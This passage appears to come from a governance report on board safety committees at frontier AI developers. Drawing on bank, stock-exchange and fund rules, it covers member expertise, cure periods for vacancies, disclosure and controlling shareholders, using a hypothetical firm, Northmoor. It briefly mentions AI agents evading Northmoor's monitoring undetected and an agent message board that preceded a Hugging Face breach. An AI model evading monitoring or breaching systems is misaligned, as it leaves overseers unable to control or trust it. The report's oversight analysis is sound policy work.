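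Both versions require at least one member with experience in "identifying, assessing, and managing risk exposures of large, complex financial firms". The chair must be independent. The bank must not have employed the chair in the previous three years, and nobody in the chair's immediate family may have been one of its executive officers in that time. The chair must also meet a stock exchange's independence standards or, if the bank holding company has no listed shares, the company must satisfy the Federal Reserve that the chair would meet them. The committee must meet at least quarterly and keep records of its decisions. At the larger banks, the Code of Federal Regulations also requires it to review reports from the chief risk officer at least quarterly.

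Regulation YY sets no minimum number of members and requires only the chair to be independent. If Northmoor followed the same model, it could put the founder and the finance chief on its safety committee under the computer scientist who now chairs it. He could count as both the independent chair and the expert, and the other two could outvote him. The exchanges' rule for audit committees would exclude the founder and the finance chief. A safety committee would do better to combine the exchanges' requirement that every member be independent with the Federal Reserve's requirement for experience in managing risk.

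The Federal Reserve's wording is also hard to apply. In 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, proposed a similar requirement for banks with at least $10 billion in assets, but withdrew it in 2025. The proposal would have required the member's experience to be "commensurate with the size, business model, complexity and risk profile" of the bank. Bank Director's *What's a Risk Expert?* said that this left unclear who would qualify, and that few large banks had such people on their boards.

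### Which expertise does an AI developer need?

Copying the bank rule word for word would reserve the seat for someone who has managed risks at a large AI developer, which would almost always mean a former insider from one of a handful of companies. California's looser rule for electric utilities calls for directors with relevant safety experience, so it would also admit people from other dangerous industries.

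Machine learning is the hardest expertise to do without. A specialist who read the evaluator's finding about Northmoor's monitoring would ask how many attempts the evaluator tried, whether the misses had a common cause, and whether a fix that passes the same tests would also catch new kinds of attempts. A director without that background might ask only whether managers had fixed the problem, and accept their word that they had.

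Security expertise concerns who can steal a model and which systems its agents can reach. Before the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, a director with this background would have had good questions about how OpenAI isolated its agents. Safety engineering in aviation or nuclear power deals with how small failures combine into large ones. An engineer from either industry would probably have seen the agents' message board and the crashed server as warnings, even with little knowledge of language models.

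Biosecurity expertise is different because it is critical for some releases but rarely needed between them. Whether a model gives real help to someone making a pathogen can depend on details of laboratory work that very few people know. The committee could therefore consult an adviser on that question instead of adding a permanent member.

For three seats, Northmoor should probably look for a machine learning specialist, someone from security or safety engineering, and someone who has challenged a chief executive. OpenAI's committee comes close to that mix. Anthropic's has no machine learning specialist, although one member runs a drug company, which has to show regulators that its products are safe.

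The other members need some technical literacy too. They should understand, for example, that failing to find a dangerous capability in a model does not prove that the model lacks it. No AI qualification has the standing that an accountancy certificate has in finance, so a board would have considerable freedom in deciding who counts as literate. Requiring a short course before a member's first vote would be crude, but easier to check than the NYSE's "reasonable period of time".

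### Is one expert enough?

Studies of audit committees suggest that members need the right kind of expertise. In *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (2005), Agrawal and Chadha compared 159 American companies that had corrected their published earnings with 159 similar companies that had not. Corrections were less likely where the board or audit committee had an independent director with financial expertise. In *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?* (2005), DeFond, Hann and Hu examined share prices around the appointment of 702 outside directors to audit committees. Prices tended to rise when the new member was an accounting expert, but did not react when the member had only other kinds of financial experience.

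If the same holds for AI, a former software executive may be a poor substitute for someone who has tested models. But the share price study shows what investors expected to benefit shareholders, who may gain from a release that harms other people. The first study shows an association, which may arise because honest companies are more willing to appoint experts. Neither study shows whether a second expert would have added anything.

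There are practical reasons to have a second expert. If only one member of a three-person committee understands the evidence, the other two will tend to defer to that person on technical questions. The committee also loses its expertise whenever that member is recused. If the former engineer joined Northmoor's committee and sat out the vote on her old monitoring system, the computer scientist would be the only specialist left. When two experts disagree, the other members can see that the question is unsettled. A company that can find only one expert could at least forbid the committee to vote on a release without that person.

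### Can staff and advisers fill the gap?

The Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers or employees. It gives the same protection to directors who rely in good faith on an outside expert, if they reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence and a manager or someone else acting for the company chose the expert with care. A committee could therefore approve a model on the advice of an expert chosen by the executive who wants to release it, and its members would ordinarily be safe from a lawsuit.

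The NYSE has a better model in its rules on executive pay, where managers have an interest in the advice. The pay committee appoints its own advisers, sets their fees and oversees their work. Before choosing an adviser, it must consider what share of its revenue the adviser's firm gets from the company, whether the adviser owns the company's shares, and any personal ties to its executives. It may still choose an adviser who is not independent. A safety committee could ask the same questions about evaluators, who may depend on a developer for model access as well as fees.

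Committee staff can follow the company's work between meetings. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has no publicly known staff of its own. Even two or three engineers who answered to the committee could read incident logs every week and tell members which incidents mattered. But if the chief executive decided their pay and promotion, they would have the same trouble staying independent as any safety team inside management.

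Neither staff nor advisers can vote, and a committee needs some knowledge of its own to use them well. If Northmoor's managers and its outside evaluator disagree about the monitoring, a committee without an expert cannot judge who is right and may well side with the managers, whom it knows better.

### How much time does the work take?

The NYSE warns prospective audit committee members to consider the existing demands on their time. If a member sits on the audit committees of more than three public companies, the board must find that this does not impair their work and publish that finding. The board can approve any number of seats this way. The rule also counts only audit committee seats, so the full-time chief executive of a large company could join without any such finding. For a safety committee, a limit on total commitments, including full-time jobs, would make more sense.

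Quarterly meetings, the minimum for banks, are too infrequent for a frontier developer. The first messages on the OpenAI agents' message board came 70 days before the company announced the Hugging Face breach, so the whole episode could have fallen between two quarterly meetings. Under Federal Reserve guidance, the chairs of bank committees should take an active part in setting agendas and deciding how much time each topic gets. A safety committee's chair also needs the power to call a meeting at short notice.

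Suppose Northmoor's committee reviews six major releases a year, each taking a member four days, and holds four regular meetings, each taking two days. Every member would need 32 days a year, before any emergencies. A retired regulator could manage that more easily than a sitting chief executive. The company would have to pay for the extra days, and that pay would make a retired director more dependent on the founder's goodwill.

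## How long may a committee stay out of compliance?

Even a well-run company will sometimes have an empty committee seat, because directors die, fall ill, change jobs or develop conflicts of interest. Rules for audit committees and investment funds therefore provide cure periods of between 30 days and a year to restore compliance, and the remaining directors can usually keep working in the meantime. This is tolerable for accounts because a company can correct them later, but an AI developer may release several models in the same period and can't always withdraw them.

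A cure clause has to specify which events start the cure period, when it ends, whom the company must notify, what the committee may do in the meantime, and what happens if the defect remains. Existing clauses differ on nearly all of these points.

### Stock exchange rules

Rule 10A-3 sets no time limit for curing most defects in an audit committee. The exception, in the text published by eCFR, is for a member who loses independence "for reasons outside the member's reasonable control". With notice to the exchange, that member may stay on the committee until the next annual meeting or for one year, whichever comes first.

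A member who chose to take a consulting job with the company would not get this extra time. But suppose Northmoor's founder bought a robotics company run by the chair of the safety committee. Companies under the same control are affiliates, so the chair would lose his independence without having done anything. If Northmoor followed Rule 10A-3, he could keep his seat and his vote for months.

The exception does not help a company whose committee member has left, but a separate Nasdaq clause on vacancies gives the company until "the earlier of the next annual shareholders meeting or one year" from the departure. If the meeting falls within 180 days of the departure, the company gets 180 days instead, so it always has between 180 days and a year. It must notify Nasdaq "immediately upon learning of the event".

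Mondaq's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Corporate Governance Rule Amendments to Cure Periods* describes the clause as covering one vacancy, so a company that lost two members at once could not rely on it. A company also cannot combine cure periods by keeping a conflicted member for as long as the rules allow and then claiming another 180 days for the empty seat.

The 180-day minimum dates from 2006. Until then, a company that lost a member shortly after its annual meeting had nearly a year to find a replacement, while one that lost a member the week before the meeting had only days. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Order Granting Approval* (2006) called this an anomaly and accepted 180 days as a reasonable time to find a director. It also made clear that the new minimum would not let a member who had lost independence stay longer. Only two groups commented, one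 for community banks and one for corporate secretaries, and both supported the change. The order does not discuss what a committee of two might miss during those 180 days.

The NYSE has no specific clause for vacancies, so its general procedures for breaches of its standards apply, according to Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two exchanges. The chief executive must promptly notify the exchange in writing once any executive officer learns of a breach. That duty originally covered only material breaches, but a proposal described in SEC (2009) extended it to "any non-compliance". The company must also send the exchange a written affirmation within five business days of a change in a required committee.

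The NYSE can then publish a reprimand letter, suspend trading in the company's shares or delist them. Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook* notes that the exchange often acts when a company fails to maintain its standards. For a breach of Rule 10A-3 itself, the NYSE must delist the company once any cure period has ended, according to Weil.

The exchanges, not Rule 10A-3, set the minimum of three members. The NYSE therefore seems free to issue only a reprimand to a company whose committee has just two members, both independent, but not to one that keeps a conflicted third member. It would also make sense to treat a conflicted member as a more serious breach than a vacancy on a safety committee, because a conflicted member can cast the deciding vote for a release, while a vacancy only deprives the committee of one person's judgment.

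### Shorter periods for investment funds

An outside firm typically manages an investment fund and earns fees from it, so the fund's independent directors have to protect investors from that firm. Section 10(e) of the Investment Company Act, as printed in the U.S. Code, suspends the requirement for independent directors when a "death, disqualification, or bona fide resignation" leaves a fund with too few of them. The suspension lasts 30 days if the board can fill the vacancy itself, or 60 days if shareholders must vote.

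The Act also lets the SEC allow more time, which it did in 2001 by adopting Rule 10e-1. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Death, disqualification, or bona fide resignation of directors* gives 90 days for a board appointment and 150 days for a shareholder vote. The SEC had proposed 60 days for board appointments, but extended this after commenters said that independent directors needed more time to choose and nominate candidates, and boards to elect them. These comments are useful evidence that 30 days is too short for a careful search, although they came partly from independent directors, who would have had to do the searching. Independent directors wrote 86 of the 142 letters on the wider set of reforms.

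A company with an empty audit committee seat is breaking a listing standard, although the exchange holds off punishing it. Under the fund rules, a fund is not in breach during the 90 days, because the law suspends the requirement for that time.

Missing the deadline also has different consequences. The SEC exempts funds from certain bans on conflicted dealings only if, among other conditions, independent directors make up a majority of the board. A fund that doesn't restore the majority in time loses those exemptions but can continue the rest of its business. This is a better model for a safety committee than delisting, because the company loses only the permissions that depended on having independent directors.

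Section 10(e)'s list of causes for a vacancy is also worth copying. It includes death, disqualification and resignation, but not removal. If Northmoor's founder voted a cautious member off the board, a clause with the same list would, on its face, give the company no extra time. Nasdaq's clause has no such list and appears to cover any vacancy.

Under fund rules, if the lawyer for a fund's independent directors starts representing the fund's manager, the lawyer can still count as independent for up to three months while the directors reconsider the choice or hire someone else. A safety committee could need similar time if its outside evaluator took on other work for the developer.

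### Northmoor's deadlines

Suppose the former nuclear regulator leaves Northmoor's committee on Monday 1 March 2027, the annual meeting is on 1 June, and Northmoor releases a major model every two months, starting on Monday 8 March. None of these clauses binds Northmoor, but the table shows the deadlines it would face if it adopted them.

| Clause | Event covered | Time allowed | Northmoor's deadline | Releases by then |
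|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10(e), board appointment | Death, disqualification or resignation | 30 days | 31 March | 1 |
| Section 10(e), shareholder vote | Same | 60 days | 30 April | 1 |
| Rule 10e-1, board appointment | Same | 90 days | 30 May | 2 |
| Rule 10A-3 | Member stays but loses independence | Until the annual meeting, or one year if sooner | 1 June, but this does not cover a resignation | 2 |
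| Rule 10e-1, shareholder vote | Death, disqualification or resignation | 150 days | 29 July | 3 |
| Nasdaq | One vacancy | Until the annual meeting, or one year if sooner, but at least 180 days | 28 August | 3 |
| NYSE | No specific clause for vacancies | At the exchange's discretion | None fixed | Unknown |

Under the NYSE's rules, Northmoor's written affirmation of the change would be due on 8 March, the day of the release.

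The deadlines depend heavily on when the member leaves. If she left on 2 June, the day after the annual meeting, Nasdaq's clause could allow the seat to stay empty until the next meeting. That might be a year away, and the company might make six releases in that time. Meetings can also be further apart. NYSE (2026) reminds companies that they must hold a meeting in each fiscal year, but a company could do so by meeting in January and then in December of the following year, nearly two years apart. Nasdaq's one-year limit prevents a vacancy from lasting that long.

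A rule for safety committees should set the deadline for replacing a director in days rather than by the date of the annual meeting. The annual meeting is a natural date because shareholders elect directors there, but the board usually chooses when to hold it, and it has no connection with model releases. There is also little reason to allow extra time for a shareholder vote at a company like Northmoor, whose founder has 60% of the votes and could usually approve a new director in writing within a day.

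OpenAI's launches between the same dates in 2025, 1 March and 28 August, show how much a developer could release during a long cure period. It launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini two days later, two open-weight models on 5 August and GPT-5 on 7 August. That makes four major launches, not counting variants or products built on those models, and two of them fell within the first 90 days. There is no sign that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had a vacancy at the time, but under Nasdaq's clause a company with a vacancy could have made all four launches before its deadline.

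### What are the two remaining members' decisions worth?

The exchanges' penalties affect a company's listing, not the decisions its committee made while a seat was empty. Northmoor's two remaining members still form a quorum, so if both voted for the release on 8 March, their approval would normally be valid.

Northmoor's own resolution might change that, because it calls for three independent members to review every major release. Two members can still do the review if this only describes the committee's usual membership, but not if it is a condition of the committee's authority. A company should make clear in the resolution which it means, because by the time a court decided, perhaps a year later, the model would already have customers.

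A later vote by the full committee could fix the formal defect, but the new member would be under pressure to agree. By then the company would have signed contracts and announced the model, so voting against it would be much more disruptive than voting to delay it would have been. The new member might also reasonably give some weight to the absence of problems so far, though that would be poor evidence about a rare danger.

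A rule could require the full committee to review, within 30 days of filling the seat, every release that the smaller committee approved. This would help only if the committee could order the company to withdraw a model. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not an open-weight model, such as the two that OpenAI released in August 2025, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it. The full committee therefore has to review open-weight models before they are released.

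### Can someone else fill the gap?

With a fixed period, anyone can work out the deadline and nobody has to approve it. But the company gets the same time for an easy search as for a hard one, and has little reason to finish early. For some other defects, Nasdaq instead lets the company submit a plan for returning to compliance (SEC 2016). A plan can suit the particular problem, but someone has to judge whether it is good enough.

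A short period that can be extended falls between the two. The U.S. Code's *Qualifications of directors* suspends the independence requirement for 90 days for business development companies, a type of fund that invests mainly in smaller businesses. The SEC may lengthen this period if the extension is "not inconsistent with the protection of investors". A developer could similarly have 45 days to fill a seat, and another 45 if it showed that it had been interviewing qualified candidates. Someone outside the company would have to grant the extension, since a board that could extend its own deadline would in effect have 90 days from the start.

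A company could fill a vacant seat on the first day by naming an alternate in advance. The alternate should pass the same independence test as the members and receive the same papers, since someone who has not read them would need a month to catch up. Delaware's provision on alternates covers members who are absent or disqualified, and someone who has resigned is arguably neither, so the board resolution should make the alternate a full member as soon as a seat becomes vacant.

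The drawback of having an alternate is that the company needs a fourth independent director, which Northmoor does not have. A company with a larger board could appoint an alternate with little difficulty.

All the independent directors on the board could also take over the committee's powers temporarily. Nasdaq similarly lets either an independent committee or a majority of the independent directors handle nominations. The committee's independence standards could still apply to the directors who take over, as under the SEC's rule on executive pay, whose independence requirements cover the directors who oversee pay even if the company has no formal pay committee.

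How well a transfer works depends on who those other directors are. Alphabet or Nvidia could probably find several who met a sensible independence test. At OpenAI, most of the nonprofit's other directors also sit on the board of the company the committee oversees. At Northmoor, the only independent directors left are the two already on the committee, so a transfer would change nothing.

### Should the committee be able to approve releases while a seat is empty?

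The most direct protection is to bar the committee from approving a release until it has all its members. The length of the cure period would then matter much less, because Northmoor could take until 30 May to find a director but could not release anything in the meantime. Managers who wanted a release would also have a good reason to help with the search.

The bar should apply only to approvals. The remaining members should still be able to halt a release, question managers and see incident reports, because the models are no safer during a vacancy. They should also be able to approve an urgent security fix or a change that only tightens a safeguard. If a developer also needs the committee's consent for dangerous tests, like those that led to the Hugging Face breach, the bar should cover that consent too.

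One objection is that a single director could block a release by resigning. Suppose Northmoor's committee was about to approve a model by two votes to one. The dissenting member could quit before the vote, and the release would have to wait for a successor. A committee of three is supposed to prevent any one member from having such a veto. A rival developer could also delay Northmoor's next model by hiring one of the committee's members.

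Requiring a "bona fide resignation", as the fund rules do, would not solve this. A director who resigns because she thinks a model is dangerous is acting in good faith. A dispute over whether she had another motive would take longer than finding her replacement.

A rule could let an approval stand if the committee gave it before the resignation, so that a member who lost the vote could not undo it by leaving. A member who resigned before the vote would give up the chance to persuade the others and any say over future models. Few directors are likely to do that over a small disagreement, so an early resignation may mean the company has a problem that justifies a few weeks' delay.

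If a committee's two remaining members can approve a release that a third opposed, hiring the third away removes an obstacle to it. Nothing suggests that Northmoor's supplier of computing power hired the former nuclear regulator for that purpose. Still, if the release had to wait for her successor, the job offer would not speed it up.

An alternate deals with both kinds of resignation, because the committee keeps its full membership no matter who leaves or why. But the founder might prefer the alternate to a current member and try to force that member out. The rule could address this by treating removals differently from resignations, as the wording of section 10(e) does, and keeping the bar in force after a removal until an independent process has chosen the successor.

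A bar also creates pressure to fill the seat with anyone available, such as one of Northmoor's fund partners. The independence test has to exclude such people, because managers who are losing money every week will be tempted to accept a weak candidate.

### Does a generous deadline make the rule hollow?

A company could comply with Nasdaq's three-member rule while having only two members for much of the time. If someone left Northmoor's committee every 1 March and the company took until 28 August to replace them, the committee would be one member short for 180 days a year, almost half the time, without the company ever missing a deadline.

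The exchanges have a reason to be patient, because delisting makes a company's shares harder to sell, which hurts the shareholders whom the audit committee is meant to protect. Delisting a sound company 30 days after a director's death would do more harm than the vacancy. Audit work also follows a yearly cycle, so the two remaining members may be able to manage for a few months without facing a major decision.

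Neither reason supports a 180-day period in which a safety committee can approve models as usual. A bar on approvals is a much lighter penalty than delisting and ends as soon as the seat is filled, so it can reasonably begin on the first day. Safety committees also make important decisions all year.

A sensible rule might bar releases immediately, allow 90 days to fill the seat, and limit the total time with a vacancy to 90 days in any 12 months. The 90 days come from the fund rules and are only a rough guide, since people who understand frontier models may be harder to find than fund directors. If searches proved to take longer, a regulator could extend the deadline while keeping the bar on releases.

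For Northmoor, this would mean postponing the release planned for 8 March. If it found a director by mid-April and gave her two weeks to study the evaluator's report, the model would come out about eight weeks late. That could be expensive, because Northmoor's competitors were not waiting. With a qualified alternate, it might have lost only a few days.

### Curing a violation is different from filling a seat

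Some AI proposals use "cure" in a different sense from committee rules. Anthropic's 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require developers to write, publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, and the outline then lists a "30-day right to cure". This right covers a company's own violations, such as failing to publish its plan, and the framework does not mention board committees.

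A cure period for a vacancy begins with an event the company may not have caused and gives it time to respond, while a right to cure a violation lets the company correct its own conduct before it is penalized. Anthropic's outline does not specify when the 30 days begin or what counts as a cure.

A right to cure makes sense for paperwork. If a developer publishes a missing document 20 days late, the public loses little. It makes less sense when a developer releases a model without the safeguards it promised. Adding them on day 29 may prevent further harm, but it cannot undo what people did with the model before then. If that counted as a full cure, a developer in a hurry could release a model without its safeguards and add them later.

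Northmoor could face both kinds of cure at once. Suppose its published plan promised that three independent directors would review every model, but it released one on 8 March after only two had reviewed it. The resignation on 1 March created a vacancy, and the release broke the plan. If the attorney general objected on 1 April and the 30 days ran from then, Northmoor would have until 1 May. Appointing a third member in April would fill the seat, but three directors would still not have reviewed the model. To cure the violation, Northmoor should at least have to let the full committee review the model, with the power to withdraw it.

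## What should be disclosed about the committee?

A deadline for filling a committee seat is hard to enforce if nobody outside the company knows the seat is empty. Outsiders need to know who sits on a board safety committee and why each member counts as independent, what powers its charter gives it, when its membership changes or falls short of the rules, and what it decides. US securities law requires listed companies to publish much of this about their audit committees but far less about a safety committee. Private companies have to publish very little about either.

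### What listed companies must publish

Most of the yearly disclosure duties are in Item 407 of the SEC's Regulation S-K. Companies usually provide this information in the proxy statement they send to shareholders before the annual meeting. They report more urgent events on Form 8-K.

| Subject | Listed company's duty | Deadline | Does it cover a safety committee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members and independence | Item 407: name the independent directors and describe the relationships the board considered | Yearly | It covers each director's independence, but not who sits on the committee |
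| Charter and powers | Item 407: publish any charters of the audit, nominating and pay committees | On the website, or with the proxy statement at least every three years | No |
| A director's departure | Form 8-K | Four business days | Yes, if the director leaves the board |
| A breach of listing standards | Form 8-K | Four business days after the exchange notifies the company, or the company notifies the exchange of a material breach | No, because the exchanges have no standards for one |
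| Use of certain exemptions from audit committee rules | Rule 10A-3 | Yearly | No |
| Decisions | Item 407: the audit committee's report on the accounts | Yearly | No |

eCFR's *§ 229.407 (Item 407) Corporate governance* requires a company to describe by type the relationships its board considered when it judged a director independent. If Northmoor were listed and the professor joined its board, shareholders would learn about her laboratory's grant only if the other directors had considered it. Independence tests miss a candidate's tie to whoever recommended them. When a nominating committee puts forward a new candidate, Item 407 also requires the company to disclose what kind of person made the recommendation, such as a shareholder, the chief executive or a search firm.

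The company must also name the members of its audit, nominating and pay committees, say how many times each committee met and describe its work. Safety committee meetings count only towards a director's combined attendance at board and committee meetings, and the company must name any director who attended fewer than 75% of them. A director who attended all 12 board and audit committee meetings but none of four safety committee meetings would have attended exactly 75%, so the company would not have to name them.

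A listed developer must disclose how its board oversees risk, including how that oversight affects the board's structure (Shannon, 2023, *SEC focuses on Item 407 board governance disclosure*). The developer could meet this duty with a general description that left out whether the safety committee had ever delayed a model.

Form 8-K has a much shorter deadline. If Northmoor were listed, it would have to report the former nuclear regulator's resignation on Monday 1 March by Friday 5 March, three days before the release. Because she left for another job, the company would have to give only the fact and date of her resignation. If she had resigned over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, it would have to describe the disagreement, list her committees and attach any letter she had written about it. If she had left the safety committee but stayed on the board,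 it would not have to report anything.

A company that relies on some of Rule 10A-3's exemptions must assess whether the exemption would materially harm the audit committee's ability to act independently. These exemptions include the extra time allowed for a member who loses independence through no fault of their own. The company does not have to make this assessment for a director who sits on both its own board and an affiliate's. A rule for safety committees should not copy that exception, because OpenAI's critics are worried about this kind of overlap.

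The audit committee's yearly report is a good model for disclosing decisions. The committee states whether it reviewed the accounts with managers, discussed them with the auditors and recommended including them in the annual report, and its members' names appear underneath. A safety committee could publish a similar statement with each major release, confirming that it had read the outside evaluator's report, discussed any open findings and approved the model. At Northmoor, only two names would appear under the three-member committee's statement.

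### What private companies must publish

Some companies without listed shares still file reports with the SEC, for example because they have sold bonds to the public. Item 407 lets them choose an exchange's definition of independence, but they must name it and apply it to every director. PwC's *Section 133 Item 407* reproduces the SEC staff's answer that companies that think their own definition is stricter may describe it in addition to the exchange's definition, but not in place of it.

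A private developer outside this system can call its directors independent without naming a test. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Our structure* called every director of the OpenAI Foundation except Altman independent. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from November 2026, cites evidence from the Musk trial that Adam D'Angelo, one of the SSC's original members, owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the California Memorandum. D'Angelo's shares may not have influenced any safety decision, but the public could not have learned about them from the word "independent".

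California's SB 53 requires large developers, listed or not, to publish how they use internal governance practices to make sure they follow their own frameworks. They do not have to name the directors responsible, describe the directors' powers or report a vacancy. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the European code. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the *Preparedness Framework*. For example, the older document commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, but the new one, which California can enforce, says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".

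California could still ask developers to disclose a committee's minimum size and its members' names. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The state has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, and these details would be easy to add.

Specific promises also give outsiders something to check. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control. The complaint does not prove that OpenAI broke the law, but the group could make it only because the promise was public. Outsiders cannot make a similar complaint about a committee if its size and duties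 are secret.

The United Kingdom requires more disclosure from its largest private companies. Regulations from 2018 apply to UK companies with more than 2,000 employees, or with turnover above £200 million and a balance sheet above £2 billion. Each must state publicly every year which corporate governance code it follows, how it applies the code and where it departs from it. A company that follows no code must explain why and describe its own arrangements. The regulations do not require a safety committee. UK companies must also report a change of director to the public register within 14 days. Northmoor is a Delaware company, so these rules do not apply to it. Even if the 14-day deadline had applied, Northmoor could have reported the resignation a week after the release.

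Being a public benefit corporation adds less disclosure than it might seem. Delaware's statute requires only a statement to shareholders at least every two years, unless the company's own documents require more, though the Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* describes these companies as having to report every year to shareholders and the public.

### OpenAI's annual report and the eight topics

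OpenAI has a stronger duty under the California Memorandum. Paragraph 17 requires its PBC to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The natural deadline for the first report was late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, though OpenAI could argue that it needs time after the year ends to write it.

The report does not appear to have been published. Not For Private Gain had found none as of September 2026, and none was among the latest posts on OpenAI's *Recent news* page on 10 November, though that page is weak evidence because it shows only a few posts. Until OpenAI publishes the report, readers cannot know which of the campaign's eight proposed topics it will cover.

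| Topic | What the campaign wants OpenAI to disclose | What is already public |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of "safety and security" | The contract wording that defines what needs the SSC's approval | The Memorandum's general terms |
| Use of the SSC's authority | When and how it delayed models or required safeguards, its part in the decisions before the Hugging Face breach, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's Pentagon contract | Kolter's testimony about two formal delays |
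| Resources | Figures for the SSC's funding, staff and access to OpenAI's technology | No sign of dedicated staff |
| Incident reporting | How OpenAI told the SSC about incidents, and what the SSC did | OpenAI's statement that the SSC will oversee the investigation of the breach |
| Dual loyalties | Conflicts that directors on both boards faced, how they resolved them, and whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers | The requirement for annual training |
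| Stop-and-assist | Preparations to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI, and help it instead | The promise itself, in OpenAI's Charter |
| Effect of selling shares to the public | Whether the nonprofit's control and the SSC's contractual rights would survive | The nonprofit's present powers |
| Independence | Which PBC directors count as independent, by what standard, and who sits on the committees reserved for them | The names of the directors |

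Very little of this is technical. The scope of the SSC's approval right and the reporting of incidents matter most because they would show whether OpenAI needed the committee's consent to resume testing on 7 July, and whether the committee knew enough to refuse. The stop-and-assist promise is important for OpenAI's mission but less relevant to the committee.

A yearly report suits charters, budgets and independence tests, which change slowly, but it is too slow for vacancies.

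### Who should receive what?

The public should get the members' names and relevant interests, the independence test, the charter, prompt notice of vacancies and the outcome of each major decision. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly rely on private disclosure, which cannot build the same trust as public disclosure. The report covers the effects of AI models, but the warning applies to committees too. For example, OpenAI must tell California's Attorney General before it materially changes the authority of its Safety and Security Committee, but it does not have to tell anyone else.

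Regulators need some information that should stay confidential, such as the technical reasons for a delay and the committee's records of a disputed release. SB 53 already divides information this way. Developers publish their frameworks but send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to California's Office of Emergency Services.

Confidential disclosure is useful only if the company provides the documents. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications. No court has tested the allegation, and OpenAI told the Associated Press that it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. A rule could avoid some of these disputes by listing the committee records that a company must hand over automatically.

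Outside evaluators need to know whom to contact on the committee and what it did with their findings. They should also be able to comment publicly on the company's account. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research's terms for its work at OpenAI. The company may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol on the evaluators' conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. OpenAI has not published the details of its own conflict of interest policy, which is odd, since the directors, unlike the evaluators, can stop a release.

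Employees are often the first to see a problem. An employee who noticed the agents' message board in May would have needed to know that the SSC existed, how to reach it and whether doing so was safe. Investors need to hear about a vacancy if it could delay a release or lead to a penalty, but they do not need the technical details. Northmoor's two fund partners would learn most of this anyway, because they sit on the board.

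### Trade secrets, security and candour

Companies can reasonably object that some disclosures would help their competitors. Even a notice that the committee had delayed a model would reveal something about the launch schedule. But in August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* announced a two-week pause and explained that the company was slowing some of its most advanced training runs to work on safeguards. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI also plans to publish a measure of its models' capabilities over time, despite the competitive sensitivity.

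OpenAI made both announcements voluntarily, and companies are more likely to disclose a delay when it makes them look careful. A duty to disclose would also cover embarrassing delays. To protect launch plans, the duty could let a company wait to report a delay until the model is released or 90 days have passed, whichever comes first. Companies have no similar reason to wait before reporting a vacancy.

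The security objection is stronger for some details. If Northmoor published exactly which attempts to evade its monitoring went unnoticed, people could exploit the gap before the company closed it. Northmoor could give those details to the regulator now and to the public after the fix. In the meantime, it could publish a notice that would reveal very little to an attacker, such as "The committee has had two members since 1 March. It has delayed a model because of an unresolved finding about monitoring."

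A company should not have to publish the committee's minutes, because directors may speak less freely if they expect to read their words in the press. The committee could still publish its votes, as the Federal Reserve's committee on interest rates does. That committee names its dissenters on the day of a decision but waits about five years to release full transcripts.

Some members might still prefer to keep their dissents secret. Secrecy would spare them public criticism, but it would not protect them from a founder who sits on the board and can find out how they voted. Publicity might even protect them, because outsiders would notice the connection if Northmoor's founder removed a director a week after she publicly voted against a release.

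Publishing votes could also encourage committees to avoid voting. Kolter testified that the SSC's requests for information had delayed models too, so a committee could hold up a release for weeks without a formal decision. Companies should therefore have to report every delay the committee caused, whether or not its members voted.

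## What changes when a developer is private or controlled?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private at the start of 2026, but only OpenAI still was by the end of November. Five of the Accord's six signatories are now listed or belong to a listed company, so the stock exchanges could set rules for most of the committees the Accord calls for. Control is now a more common obstacle than private ownership. At Anthropic, Meta and xAI's parent, SpaceX, a single holder can choose most or all of the directors, including those on a safety committee.

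### Who owned the developers in late 2026?

| Developer | Shares | Who controls the votes | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed | A trust elects four of seven directors; the founders have 50.1% of the votes on general matters | 19 November 2026 |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Listed | Elon Musk, with about 85% | June 2026 |
| Meta | Listed | Entities linked to Mark Zuckerberg, with about 56.1% | October 2026 |
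| Alphabet, including Google | Listed | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with slightly over half between them | 2025 |
| Microsoft | Listed | No controlling shareholder | November 2026 |
| Nvidia | Listed | No controlling shareholder | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Not listed | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director of the PBC | September 2026 |

These facts go out of date quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed to list its shares on Nasdaq, and trading began 24 days later. The company raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX had set the previous record in June, after merging with xAI in February. Dina reported in July that OpenAI was considering a listing as soon as 2027, and Not For Private Gain wrote in September that the listing might come sooner.

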